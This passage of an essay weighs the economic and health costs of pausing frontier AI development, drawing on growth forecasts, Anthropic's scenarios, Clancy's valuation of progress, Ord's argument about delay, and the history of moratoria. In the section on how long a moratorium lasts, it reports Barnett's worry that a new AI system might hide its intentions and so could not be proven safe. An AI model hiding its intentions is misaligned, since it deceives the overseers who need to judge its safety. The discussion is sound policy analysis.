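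Whether the loop accelerates or dies out depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI systems take one year to double their own efficiency, they can then do the work of twice as many researchers. If the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much work, it takes nine months, the one after that takes less than seven, and progress keeps speeding up. If each doubling instead requires three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and progress slows down. In the equation, if R rises in proportion to A, growth accelerates when λ + φ is greater than 1. This condition is easier to meet if better technology also brings in money for more chips, because the number of AI researchers can then grow faster than their efficiency.

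In the accelerating example, the times add up to four years, after which the formula gives infinite technology. Growiec and Prettner rule this out on physical grounds but think a strong acceleration remains possible. Research also has its own bottlenecks, such as clinical trials that take years because patients take years to recover or relapse. According to The Economist's *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?*, Philippe Aghion and others raised a different doubt in 2017, that AI might supply better fishermen without adding fish to the pond. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, sets out one of the standard models of AI and growth, which covers automation of both production and research.

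Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* whether AI will resemble the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The dynamo led to further inventions across the economy, and the microscope helped scientists make discoveries, so both had longer-lasting effects on growth. During a pause in frontier development, firms could continue to automate tasks with existing models, but research that depends on better models would have to wait. A pause would therefore cost little if AI mostly resembles the light bulb and is already fairly complete.

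History gives some support to both sides. Jones's 150 years of steady growth suggest that even great inventions don't change the growth rate. But *Eureka all day long* (2025), an article in The Economist, reports that growth in world output rose from about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 to 0.5 percent between 1700 and 1820 and 2.8 percent in the 20th century. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to the idea of another such acceleration, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They judged that none was decisive and that AI able to replace human labor broadly could plausibly make growth about ten times faster. Their conclusion is about what is possible and is not a forecast for the 2030s, which anyone estimating the cost of a pause in the next few years needs.

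### What forecasters expect

The lowest well-known estimate, made by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu in 2024, is now mostly of historical interest. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. According to Price of Thinking's *Productivity growth*, he assumed that AI could affect about a fifth of American work tasks and that firms could profitably automate about a quarter of those soon, or 5 percent of all tasks. A saving of around 14 percent on those tasks raises productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Goldman Sachs assessed the same technology with more optimistic assumptions and expected about 1.5 percentage points a year.

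Korinek, who now works at Anthropic, has since argued that Acemoglu described the AI of 2024 reasonably well but left out both the improvement of later models and their use in building better ones. His comments appear in notes to the podcast episode *Will AI transform economic growth?*. The criticism seems fair. Acemoglu's method values a fixed set of abilities, so it cannot measure the cost of pausing their improvement.

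A later estimate by Anthropic's economists also assumed that AI abilities stay fixed, but it was much higher. TIME reported their finding that the models then available could raise annual growth in American labor productivity by 1.8 percentage points over a decade, enough to double the average rate since 2019. If that is right, existing models could add quite a lot of growth even if frontier development paused. Anthropic sells these models, so its estimates deserve some extra caution.

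Most people who have given formal forecasts expect modest growth. Karger and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public. The median forecast in each group was 2.5 percent annual growth by 2030, compared with a typical official or private forecast of 2.0 percent for the medium run. The researchers also asked about a scenario in which AI surpasses humans at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Klement notes in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that even in this scenario, AI industry insiders were the only group whose median forecast was above 4 percent. These medians conceal wide disagreement among individuals.

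The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect faster growth than the survey respondents but much slower growth than the technologists. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they say that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They think advances in capability affect GDP only after long and unpredictable lags. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. If growth would otherwise have been 4.5 percent, the three-year pause in the previous section's example costs 7 percent of income, compared with 52 percent if it would have been 30 percent.

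Moll, though not Imas, has bet against explosive growth. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill wins $40,000 for charity if inflation-adjusted American GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Otherwise he pays Moll $10,000. To keep the bet about AI, the terms count growth only from the previous peak, so a recovery from a recession cannot trigger a payment. They also count only humans in the population and use official statistics. Andrew Ho has made similar bets with Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen for larger sums.

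At these odds, the bet shows only that MacAskill thinks the chance of such growth is above 20 percent and Moll thinks it is below. It is also a poor test of the essay, because Moll would win even if the economy grew 12 percent a year, which the essay calls extremely unlikely.

### Scenarios and predictions of a boom

Anthropic published three scenarios for the American economy in September 2026. The technical report, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), models each job as a set of tasks and calculates how different levels of AI capability would affect output, wages and unemployment up to 2030. Financial Express's *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* gives the results for output in 2025 prices, and Axios's *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes the scenario with the least change.

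| Scenario | AI in 2030 | US GDP in 2030 | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Used for 4% of all tasks | $34.1 trillion | +1.6% |
| Substantial | Can do half of knowledge work, but firms do not use it for all of that | $36.3 trillion | +8.3% |
| Extreme | Better than people at most knowledge work, which it does almost entirely on its own | $44.4 trillion | +32.4% |

Annual growth reaches 15 percent in the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, who do not present any of their scenarios as a prediction. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that unemployment in that scenario also rises well beyond the level of a typical recession. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told an audience at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that one internal model suggested a $44 trillion economy by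 2030 if AI spread through the economy in the coming year, though he acknowledged that the figure sounded far-fetched.

Charles Jones co-wrote both this report and the weak-links paper, in which AI-driven acceleration adds only 4 percent to output by 2040. The two results do not necessarily conflict. The weak-links paper projects automation from its past pace, whereas the extreme scenario assumes that AI repeatedly improves itself and that firms adopt it very fast. The scenario also ends in 2030, too early to show whether 15 percent growth would last. By then AI has taken over knowledge work but not physical work, so physical work should begin to hold growth back. The scenarios therefore do not support extending the 15 percent to 2040.

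Amodei has given a similar figure, 10 to 15 percent a year. But he also said there was no scientific way to calculate whether growth would be 5, 10 or 15 percent, according to the Czech outlet e15's *Umělá inteligence nastupuje, ale k 15procentnímu růstu má daleko*. Moll and Imas quote even higher predictions from other technologists, including one of 30 percent a year "and beyond" from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*.

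Some predictions have changed quickly. In December 2025, Musk wrote that double-digit growth would come within 12 to 18 months (NDTV Profit, *Triple-Digit US GDP Growth In 5 Years*, 2025). By September 2026, he was guessing about 4 percent, or perhaps more, for the following year (The Tribune, *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*).

Cathie Wood, head of the investment firm ARK Invest, argued in 2026 that real growth would probably reach double digits because the number of tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, had risen 25-fold in a year. Huxiu's *木头姐预言AI推理Token用量增长25倍或使美国GDP达两位数增长* (2026), a Chinese commentary, objects that GDP measures the value of output, not the amount of activity, and that plentiful AI-generated work may become cheap. It also reports that ARK assumes productivity growth of 5 to 7 percent and labor force growth of about 1 percent, which add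 up to 6 to 8 percent, less than the double-digit growth Wood predicts.

A simulation by RAND, the American research organization, comes closer than any of these forecasts to measuring what a pause would affect. The researchers compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it works independently and can replace them. Growth in the second world was higher by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6, because a minority of runs with very fast growth raised the average. The median implies that a three-year pause beginning while AI was still mainly an assistant would reduce income by about 7 percent. RAND describes its results as an upper bound because the researchers assume that companies have made autonomous AI safe and deployed it successfully, which nobody has shown to be possible.

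In *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) worked backward from investors' spending on AI to the growth that might justify it. They found between 5 and 58 percentage points of additional cumulative growth by 2030, depending on the scenario, and expected long-run growth of about 7 percent a year, with substantial risk. This shows that some well-informed people act on a different baseline from Moll and Imas's. But investors have been wrong about new technologies before, and any mistakes they make carry over into an estimate based on their spending.

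For the next decade or so, growth of 4 to 5 percent seems a better central assumption than 20 to 30 percent. The higher figures depend on machines that can do nearly all physical and mental work, and on firms building them in enormous numbers. The two forecasts are compatible, because Growiec and Prettner describe an economy after full automation, while Moll and Imas describe the years before it. If fast growth would otherwise begin in 2045, a three-year pause in the late 2020s could delay that too. Most of the pause's cost would then arrive almost two decades after it, and the present value of that cost would depend heavily on the discount rate.

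### What the statistics show so far

By late 2026, AI had clearly raised investment, but its effect on productivity was uncertain. AI-related technology investment added about 0.5 percentage points to American growth in 2025, according to the IMF annual report covered in Gulf News' *IMF says AI could transform economic policy* (2026). Building a data center adds to GDP at once, even if the firms that later use it never produce more. The IMF also noted that American productivity growth had accelerated over several years and that early use of AI might explain part of this. Messer (2026) argues in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that the boom does not yet appear in the productivity data, and won't until companies stop using AI mainly to cut costs and start building with it.

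Nobody has separated the effect of AI from other causes of the acceleration, so both descriptions could be accurate. Huxiu reports that overall American GDP grew at an annual rate of 1.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, below the 2.1 percent that markets had expected. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, but this rate is far below double-digit growth.

The IMF's chief economist, Silvana Tenreyro, said in October that its baseline forecast has the investment boom fading over time, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI boom bolstered growth in global trade, benefiting China and India* (2026). If the boom continued without making firms more productive, she said, the gains to growth would be smaller and inflation higher.

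Weak productivity data are weaker evidence against a later acceleration than they may seem. In models with bottlenecks, most of the gain comes late, when machines take over the last tasks that hold up the rest. Firms also have to reorganize before they benefit from a new technology, and Growiec and Prettner note that productivity can stagnate or even fall during that period. The data do count against predictions that the boom would already have arrived. Anthropic's economists told Axios that the next year or two could reveal which of their scenarios the economy is following.

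GDP may also miss some of what AI already contributes, according to a column in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development* (IMF 2026). Statisticians count the cost of building a factory as investment, which adds to GDP, but companies often record the cost of training a model as an ordinary expense, so the model does not appear as a new asset. The column concludes that GDP overstates AI's immediate contribution, because it includes huge spending on equipment, and understates the wider gains as other firms become more productive. Statisticians had similar trouble measuring the contribution of information technology in its early years.

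Falling prices can also make GDP understate the benefits of AI. If an AI model answers a legal question for a few cents instead of $300, many more people can get advice, but spending on it may fall. Statisticians try to adjust for lower prices, but they can easily miss this drop if they treat the AI service as a new product instead of a cheaper version of the old one. GDP also excludes the value of extra years of life, so even a perfect GDP forecast would leave out most of a new medicine's benefit to patients.

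## What a year of delay costs in income and lives

If AI would have raised growth to 4.5 percent a year, a one-year pause that holds growth at 2 percent leaves the economy about 2.4 percent smaller than it would have been. A whole country would bear that loss, perhaps for decades, so the total can reach trillions of dollars.

### From ninety dollars to trillions

In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (April 2026), Matt Clancy, an economist at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates the value of slightly faster progress. He considers a scenario in which American output per person grows by 2.1 percent for one year, then returns to its long-run average growth of 2 percent. Output per person is about $90,000, so the extra 0.1 percent is worth $90 per person, or $30.6 billion for 340 million people. Clancy assumes that people receive the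 extra $90 every year from then on, because new technologies build on older ones. The average American is about 40 and would retire at 65, so he counts 25 years of gains, which total $765 billion across the population.

Clancy then adds the value of health gains. American life expectancy has risen by about 0.1 years per year for several decades. Growth of 2.1 percent is 5 percent faster than growth of 2 percent, so he assumes that health gains also speed up by 5 percent, which adds 1.8 days to each life. The US Department of Health and Human Services values a statistical life-year at between $282,000 and $1.5 million. At the low figure, 1.8 days is worth $1,410 per person, or $479 billion in all, which brings the total for income and health to about $1.2 trillion. At the high figure, the health gain alone would be worth about $2.6 trillion.

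Clancy's calculation can also estimate the losses from a pause, though he wasn't writing about one. The gap between 2 and 4.5 percent growth is 25 times the gap he considered. At that scale, each American would forgo $2,250 a year, and the country about $19 trillion over 25 years, before discounting. The US economy produces about $31 trillion a year, so this loss equals seven to eight months of output. If the health gains also scaled up by 25, each American would lose about 46 days of life expectancy, worth another $12 trillion. The total cost of the pause would then be about $31 trillion, or a year of output.

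The calculation relies on four assumptions, and some of them are much safer for a tenth of a percentage point than for 2.5 points.

Clancy assumes the change is permanent, or at least lasts until people retire. If the economy instead caught up steadily over the ten years after a pause, the lost income would be about $3.8 trillion, a fifth of the original figure.

He also assumes people share the gains broadly. If the gains went mostly to the owners of machines, as in Korinek and Suh's model, an ordinary household would lose much less than $2,250 a year from a pause. The total dollar loss would be the same, but it would reduce wellbeing less because it would fall mainly on rich people.

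Scaling the result by 25 also assumes that the costs are linear, which is reasonable for income but doubtful for health. The value of a life-year comes from people's choices about very small risks. Someone might well pay $1,410 for 1.8 more days of life but not $35,250, more than a third of average annual output per person, for 46 days.

The weakest assumption is that medical progress speeds up in step with the economy. AI that automates accounting would raise output without advancing medicine. AI could also save many lives by discovering a cheap drug, with little effect on GDP. The $12 trillion figure for health is therefore much more speculative than the $19 trillion figure for income.

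### What discounting does to the total

The $19 trillion is the sum of 25 yearly losses of $765 billion each. (Clancy's total for income is also $765 billion, but it covers all 25 years.) The table shows what those losses are worth today at different discount rates, and how much larger the sum becomes if they never end.

| Discount rate | Same dollar loss for 25 years | Same dollar loss forever | Loss forever, growing 2% a year with the economy |
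|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $19.1 trillion | no limit | no limit |
| 1% | $16.8 trillion | $76.5 trillion | no limit |
| 3% | $13.3 trillion | $25.5 trillion | $76.5 trillion |
| 5% | $10.8 trillion | $15.3 trillion | $25.5 trillion |
| 7% | $8.9 trillion | $10.9 trillion | $15.3 trillion |

The discount rate changes the 25-year figure by a factor of about two. The rate matters far more if the loss is permanent, because most of the total then comes from the distant future.

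Clancy says that his short calculation ignores discounting, population change, people not yet born and the growth of the $90 over time. He therefore built a fuller model, which also gives about $1.2 trillion with its default settings. The two results probably agree because some of his shortcuts overstate the value of progress and others understate it. As Clancy explains in *What is progress worth?*, the model calculates the yearly cash payments that would make people as well off as faster progress would, then the amount needed today to fund those payments at a market interest rate. Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), the calculator's web page, says that the model follows the faster and slower paths for 300 years.

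In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2022) imagine something closer to an actual pause. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones of the weak-links argument.) A country stops all innovation for one year and then resumes the same projects where it left off, so productivity reaches every later level a year late. If innovation normally raises income per person by a fraction g each year, they value the loss at g/r of a year's output, where r is the discount rate. With American growth of 1.8 percent and a discount rate of 5 percent, a year without innovation costs 36 percent of annual output. The country saves the money it would have spent on research and development, about 2.7 percent of output, so it loses about $13 for every dollar it saves.

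Jones and Summers then consider why this estimate might be too high. If research takes an average of 20 years to pay off, the loss falls to about $5 per dollar saved. If inventions are useful only once firms build them into new machines, the cost of the machines counts too, and the loss falls to between $4 and $5.30. Allowing for better health, or for official statistics that understate growth, raises it again. Their calculation covers all innovation, most of which would continue during an AI pause. But it suggests that, if AI research is about as productive as research in general, the money AI companies saved by not training new models would offset little of the lost income.

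In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) discounts future benefits for an unusual reason. Each year there is some chance that past trends will stop being a useful guide to the future, for instance because AI causes explosive growth or human extinction. He gives less weight to later benefits because that break may already have happened by then. His main model assumes that halting science for a year affects neither the chance of a break nor what follows it. This is reasonable for university science, but it can't hold for a pause in frontier AI, because the point of such a pause is to change when the break comes and how it turns out. This kind of calculation can value ordinary progress, but it leaves out the possibilities that matter most to people debating a pause.

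### Whether the late path catches up

Clancy compares faster progress to a runner who sprints briefly, returns to the old pace and stays ahead. By the same reasoning, a temporary pause in AI development would leave progress behind where it would otherwise have been, even after the old pace resumes. But if progress has an upper limit, the delayed path eventually reaches it too, and the gap closes.

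Suppose that income per person climbs to ten times its present level and then stops rising. With a one-year delay, people reach that ceiling a year later and lose nothing after that. The total shortfall is nine years of today's income per person, however long the climb takes, because the delay adds one year at today's level and removes one year at the ceiling. If income instead grows without limit, so does the total shortfall.

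Nine years of income is $810,000 per person, compared with $56,250 in the 25-year calculation. Much of this loss falls on people who are already several times richer than Americans today, so each lost dollar reduces wellbeing less than it would now. In Clancy's 2023 report, a year of life is worth 2 units of wellbeing at today's income and 4.3 units at ten times that income, because the value rises with the logarithm of income. Each person therefore loses 2.3 units from the delay, slightly more than the value of one year of life at today's income.

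The philosopher Toby Ord has worked out the general case. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws a curve of how well humanity is doing at each moment, so that the area under the curve is the total value of the future. He asks what happens if someone shifts the curve slightly earlier, and notes that a delay has the opposite effect. For a short delay of d years, his results are approximately:

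If humanity's end date is fixed: loss = (v_end − v_now) × d

If the end date moves with progress: gain = v_now × d

Here v_now is the value of a current year, and v_end is the value of humanity's final year. If the end date is fixed, for example because an asteroid will destroy humanity on a particular day, a delay means people lose time at the best level they would have reached. If humanity will eventually invent something that destroys it, the end date moves with progress, so a one-year delay also postpones the destruction by a year. People still live through all the better years, only later, and they get an extra year like the present one. In both cases, the size of the effect does not depend on how long humanity lasts.

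In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord uses this result to criticize the standard economic case for faster progress. Economists usually assume that progress continues forever, so there is always more of the curve to bring forward. He finds this "troublingly reminiscent of a Ponzi scheme", since each year's people receive benefits that would have gone to the next year's, and nobody has to bear the loss unless humanity ends. Ord thinks the value of progress depends on what will eventually end humanity, which studies of progress rarely discuss. He stresses that he isn't arguing that progress is bad.

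The objection is strongest against the endless losses in the last two columns of the table. It is weaker against a sum over 25 years, because people would still have been $2,250 a year richer until they retired, whatever happens in the year 3000. But a 25-year sum can't show whether they would have gained at the expense of people who live later. Discounting hides the same problem in the fuller model, because at 3 percent a year, a dollar 300 years from now is worth about a hundredth of a cent today. Ord accepts that economists should discount money, partly because people will probably be richer later and get less from each dollar, but he rejects giving less weight to people's wellbeing simply because they live later.

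Ord's results don't settle whether a pause in AI would be good, because he considers a delay to all kinds of progress, whereas a pause would hold back one technology and let safety research, laws and institutions continue to develop. A delay also leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that already exist, such as nuclear war, and Ord notes that such risks could reverse his second result. Still, someone who thinks AI could end humanity can't judge a delay by an estimate of lost income alone.

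### Medicine that arrives late

GDP leaves out health gains, which can be very large. In *The Value of Health and Longevity*, Murphy and Topel estimated that Americans' gains in life expectancy after 1970 added about $3.2 trillion a year to national wealth, equal to about half of GDP.

Clancy reached a similar conclusion about science worldwide. Global life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.34 years per year for decades. He attributes 56 percent of the rise to the direct and indirect effects of science. If so, a year without any science would eventually shorten each person's life by about 69 days. In his basic calculation, that loss is about twice as bad as the lost income. Income mattered more in his calculation for the United States, partly because life expectancy has risen much more slowly there than worldwide.

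During a pause in frontier development, patients would lose only the medical progress that requires better models. Nobody knows how much progress that is, but we can use Clancy's figures to estimate the effects of a one-year pause under different assumptions.

| Pace of medical progress with better AI | Life expectancy lost per American | Value at $282,000 per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 4 days | $1 trillion |
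| Twice as fast | 37 days | $10 trillion |
| Ten times as fast | 11 months | $86 trillion |

Amodei's prediction about curing most major diseases probably belongs in the last row. The dollar value in that row is hard to take literally because it comes to about $250,000 per person, more than people could pay out of an average income. Eleven months of life for every American would still be a huge loss. These figures exclude radical life extension, which would matter most to people who are already old.

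About 60 million people die each year. If treatments developed with AI would eventually prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in around 600,000 additional deaths, about as many as malaria causes in a year. If they would prevent 10 percent, it would result in six million. Whether the treatments take five years or thirty to spread affects when these deaths occur but not how many there are, as long as the delay postpones every stage by a year. Life-years are a better measure than deaths, because counting deaths treats a vaccine that saves a child as equal to a drug that gives an 85-year-old two more years.

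A pause in AI might not delay every stage of drug development, however. A promising drug needs several years of human trials before doctors can prescribe it widely. If laboratories already have more good candidates than hospitals can test, a year without better AI would leave fewer drugs waiting for trials but delay few treatments. If researchers don't understand a disease well enough to find good candidates, as seems to be true of Alzheimer's, patients might wait the full extra year. Better AI could also help with trials, for instance by identifying drugs that are likely to fail. The harm to patients from a pause probably varies a great deal from disease to disease.

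Most of the deaths would also come long after the pause. Jones and Summers cite evidence that companies' research usually takes three to six years to reach its peak in the market, and academic research takes about 20 years to affect productivity in industry. Medical research that a pause prevented in 2027 would therefore have saved lives mostly in the 2030s and 2040s.

Governments could save some lives by speeding up clinical trials. *28 Thoughts on Abundance and Growth*, from the Abundance and Growth Fund at Coefficient Giving, where Clancy works, argues that faster discovery makes it more valuable to remove bottlenecks such as slow approval. Trial reform would therefore be worth somewhat less during a pause, but it could still help with drugs that laboratories have already found. Governments could carry out the same reforms without a pause, so the benefits don't strictly offset its cost.

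### People in poor countries

An estimate in dollars gives the most weight to the richest people. Coefficient Giving assumes in its work that a 10 percent rise in income is equally good for a person whatever they earned before. Under this assumption, losing $25 a year is as bad for someone who lives on $1,000 as losing $2,250 is for the average American. If a delay reduced everyone's income by the same percentage, a calculation that counted only people in the United States would miss about 96 percent of the harm, because about 4 percent of the world's people live there.

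Valuing health in dollars has the same effect. The value of a statistical life-year rises with income, so an American's year counts many times as much as a Malawian's. Clancy avoids this in his 2023 report by valuing a year of life today equally for everyone.

But a delay might not reduce everyone's income by the same percentage, and certainly not at the same time. Jones and Summers point out that developing countries also benefit from inventions made in rich ones, usually after a longer wait. They did not estimate these benefits, even though the rich countries they studied contain only 17 percent of the world's population. If a country takes 15 years to adopt a technology, delaying its invention by a year costs that country nothing for the first 15 years. The delay may cost little even then if the country's main obstacle is a lack of electricity or roads.

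AI could spread faster than earlier technologies because people can use it on a phone, so poor countries would bear the cost of a pause sooner. In some respects, they also have more to gain from better medicine because their people die younger. But many of those deaths are from diseases that doctors already know how to prevent or treat, and paying for mosquito nets or antibiotics doesn't require better AI. The cost to poor countries could easily be the largest part of the total, but it is also among the least certain.

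### How long a moratorium lasts

All these figures are for a single year, but a pause could last much longer than its supporters intend. In 2023, Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments would impose restrictions with no fixed end date that delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He thought they might ban it outright, extend a temporary pause, or regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it. Germany's nuclear shutdown is an example of a temporary pause that was extended. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government shut down its oldest reactors for three months. Most never restarted, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023.

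The best-known counterexample is the pause in some research on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. The pause seems to have done patients little harm. In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments until they understood the dangers. About seven months later, in February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. The US government issued safety guidelines the following year and later relaxed them. By 1982, diabetics could buy human insulin made with the technique.

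Governments have kept their bans on human germline editing, which changes genes that children inherit. In 2015, the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of it. The ban is part of a yearly spending law and would expire if Congress didn't renew it, but Congress has repeatedly renewed it. An end date is therefore a weaker safeguard against a lasting ban than it looks, because legislators may find it easier to renew a ban than to defend letting it lapse.

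Scientists could show that recombinant DNA work was safe more easily than they can for germline editing. Biologists could test recombinant DNA in weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, and they grew more confident as nothing went wrong. The surest evidence about germline editing would come from children with edited genes, and the bans prevent anyone from collecting it. Scientists and companies also had many immediate uses for recombinant DNA, whereas few families need germline editing to have a healthy child.

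Research on some dangerous viruses falls between the two. In 2014, the US government stopped funding experiments that could make these viruses more dangerous. It resumed funding in 2017 under a new review system, then suspended funding for dangerous work of this kind again in 2025.

Many people want to use AI, as they did recombinant DNA, and researchers could test existing models throughout a pause. But Barnett doubts that anyone could soon prove a new system safe, because it might hide its intentions. If a law required such proof, the pause could last for decades. He also expects governments to become more reluctant to end a pause as it goes on, because chips and methods would keep improving and companies could make a sudden leap in capability when it ended.

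Barnett concludes that an indefinite pause is a bad goal, but his argument also gives a reason to doubt that a pause would last so long. A country that broke a worldwide ban could become enormously rich, and Barnett thinks maintaining one for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. The greater the benefits of AI, the more people would lose from a long pause and the harder it would be to sustain.

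Even a small chance of a very long pause adds a lot to the expected cost. If annual growth would otherwise have been 4.5 percent and a pause holds it at 2 percent, income is 2.4 percent lower after one year and 38 percent lower after twenty. If a one-year pause has a 10 percent chance of lasting twenty years, income twenty years from now is on average about 6 percent lower. Reducing that chance to 2 percent would cut the average loss to about 3 percent.

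## What keeps growing while frontier development stops

During a pause, firms would still have today's models, which most have barely begun to use, so AI could keep adding to growth. The cost of a pause therefore depends on how much of AI's contribution to growth requires models that nobody has trained yet. Most estimates so far assume instead that growth falls to 2 percent during a pause, as if AI would stop contributing as soon as training stopped.

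*Financial Costs of an AI Pause*, an investor's May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calls this share training dependence and models a pause with values of 25, 50 and 80 percent. The investor admits that some of the model's assumptions are fairly arbitrary. The table shows how much lower income would be at each value in the earlier example of a three-year pause, again assuming that the economy would grow 2 percent a year without AI.

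| Yearly growth without a pause | 25% of AI's contribution needs new models | 50% | 80% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| 10% | 5% | 11% | 16% | 20% |
| 30% | 15% | 29% | 43% | 52% |

The share would probably change over time. Firms would find the easiest uses of existing models early, so the third year of a pause would cost more than the first.

### How much firms use AI now

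The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks and asks whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. In the survey for 3 to 16 November 2025, 17.3 percent said they had. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports a share of 24.6 percent for 21 September to 4 October 2026. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports a higher average among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7 percent over the six latest surveys. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and that September 7 to 13 percent of firms said yes, depending on their size. Most of the apparent surge in adoption between the two series comes from the change of question.

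Other surveys produce much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 percent of firms actively use AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners in August 2026 and found that 86 percent used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). All the owners surveyed had been through Goldman's program for entrepreneurs, so they are probably keener on AI than most small-business owners.

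Most of these users make limited use of AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that only 18 percent of Goldman's AI users had fully integrated it into their core operations. The same percentage used agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and 73 percent spent nothing or less than $100 a month. The executives in the four-country survey averaged 1.5 hours of AI use a week. Across the American workforce, generative AI accounted for 5.7 percent of working hours in August 2025, according to Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis research cited in a commentary in The National. That figure is more than a year old, and the share has probably risen since.

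Nine in ten of the executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

If the share of American businesses using AI kept rising at the past year's pace, it would reach three quarters in about six years. A three-year pause would end well before then, while many firms were still starting to use models that predated it.

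Low use doesn't prove that wider use would bring large gains, though. Some firms may have tried AI and found that correcting its mistakes took longer than doing the work themselves. In a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools. The commentary in The National attributes this to the way companies organize work. But METR tested individual programmers on code they already knew well, so the result fits the simpler explanation that the early 2025 tools were not good enough for them.

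### Forty years from power station to productivity

Slow results are normal when firms have to reorganize before they can benefit from a technology. Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half around 1920. Manufacturing productivity then grew by about 5 percent a year during the 1920s, far faster than before. The economic historian Paul David made this lag of roughly forty years famous when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity.

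In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. When owners switched to electricity, they at first replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but had few other benefits. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and put up lighter, single-story buildings. Few owners would tear down a working factory to do this, so many waited until they needed a new one.

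The comparison with electrification gives only limited support for a pause, because electrical engineers kept improving the technology after 1882. Over the next forty years they developed alternating current, much cheaper generation and better small motors, all of which factories needed. The history shows that benefits arrive late, but not how large they would have been if that work had stopped. Today's AI models may be like the motors of 1920, which mostly needed new factories, or like those of 1885, which still needed a great deal of engineering.

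### Growth from models that no longer improve

Besides Plan A, Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe Plan S, a nearly complete halt that still lets companies run existing models and build data centers for them. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he guesses that even if progress stopped today, the next 20 years would bring a change as large as the internet. He says people have hardly begun to explore the software and businesses they could build on current models.

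A change as large as the internet doesn't necessarily bring fast growth. Apart from about ten years of faster growth after 1995, the long-run growth rate of the United States hardly changed when people went online. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario by the investor who modeled a pause, forecasts much slower growth under Plan S than under Plan A.

The growth of more than 80 percent a year in Plan A comes from far better AI than anyone has now. Growth stays at about that rate after AI reaches the plan's ceiling, the level of top human experts, in the mid-2030s, because firms can still make more copies. Governments limit growth to roughly one doubling a year because they fear that anything faster would be destabilizing. Suppose AI workers at the ceiling start out doing as much work as 1 percent of the human workforce, and their number doubles every year. They raise the total amount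 of work done by about 1 percent in the first year and by 39 percent in the seventh. Eventually the total comes close to doubling each year, though no individual AI has improved. A halt at that level reduces growth relatively little because the AI can already replace people, whereas copies of today's models would soon be limited by the tasks they cannot do.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, uses its growth figures to answer the charge of degrowth. He writes that the slow world he imagines would grow faster than the fast world that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as quickly as possible, imagine. The two forecasts assume different things about how powerful AI will be. If AI is as limited as the accelerationists' growth figures imply, Plan A won't bring triple-digit growth either. If it is as powerful as Alexander thinks, racing ahead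 would bring even faster growth for as long as people survived it. He supports the delay because he expects catastrophe without it, and the growth figures add little to that reason.

The forum commenter who told Barnett that growth would pass 5 percent a year with AI frozen at its 2027 level based that forecast on robots. The commenter thought current AI was already intelligent enough for a fair amount of manual labor, and that the remaining problems were ordinary engineering, such as choosing which designs to mass-produce and training robots for particular jobs. They expected robots to replace at least 10 percent of manual labor by 2030 even if a pause began by 2027.

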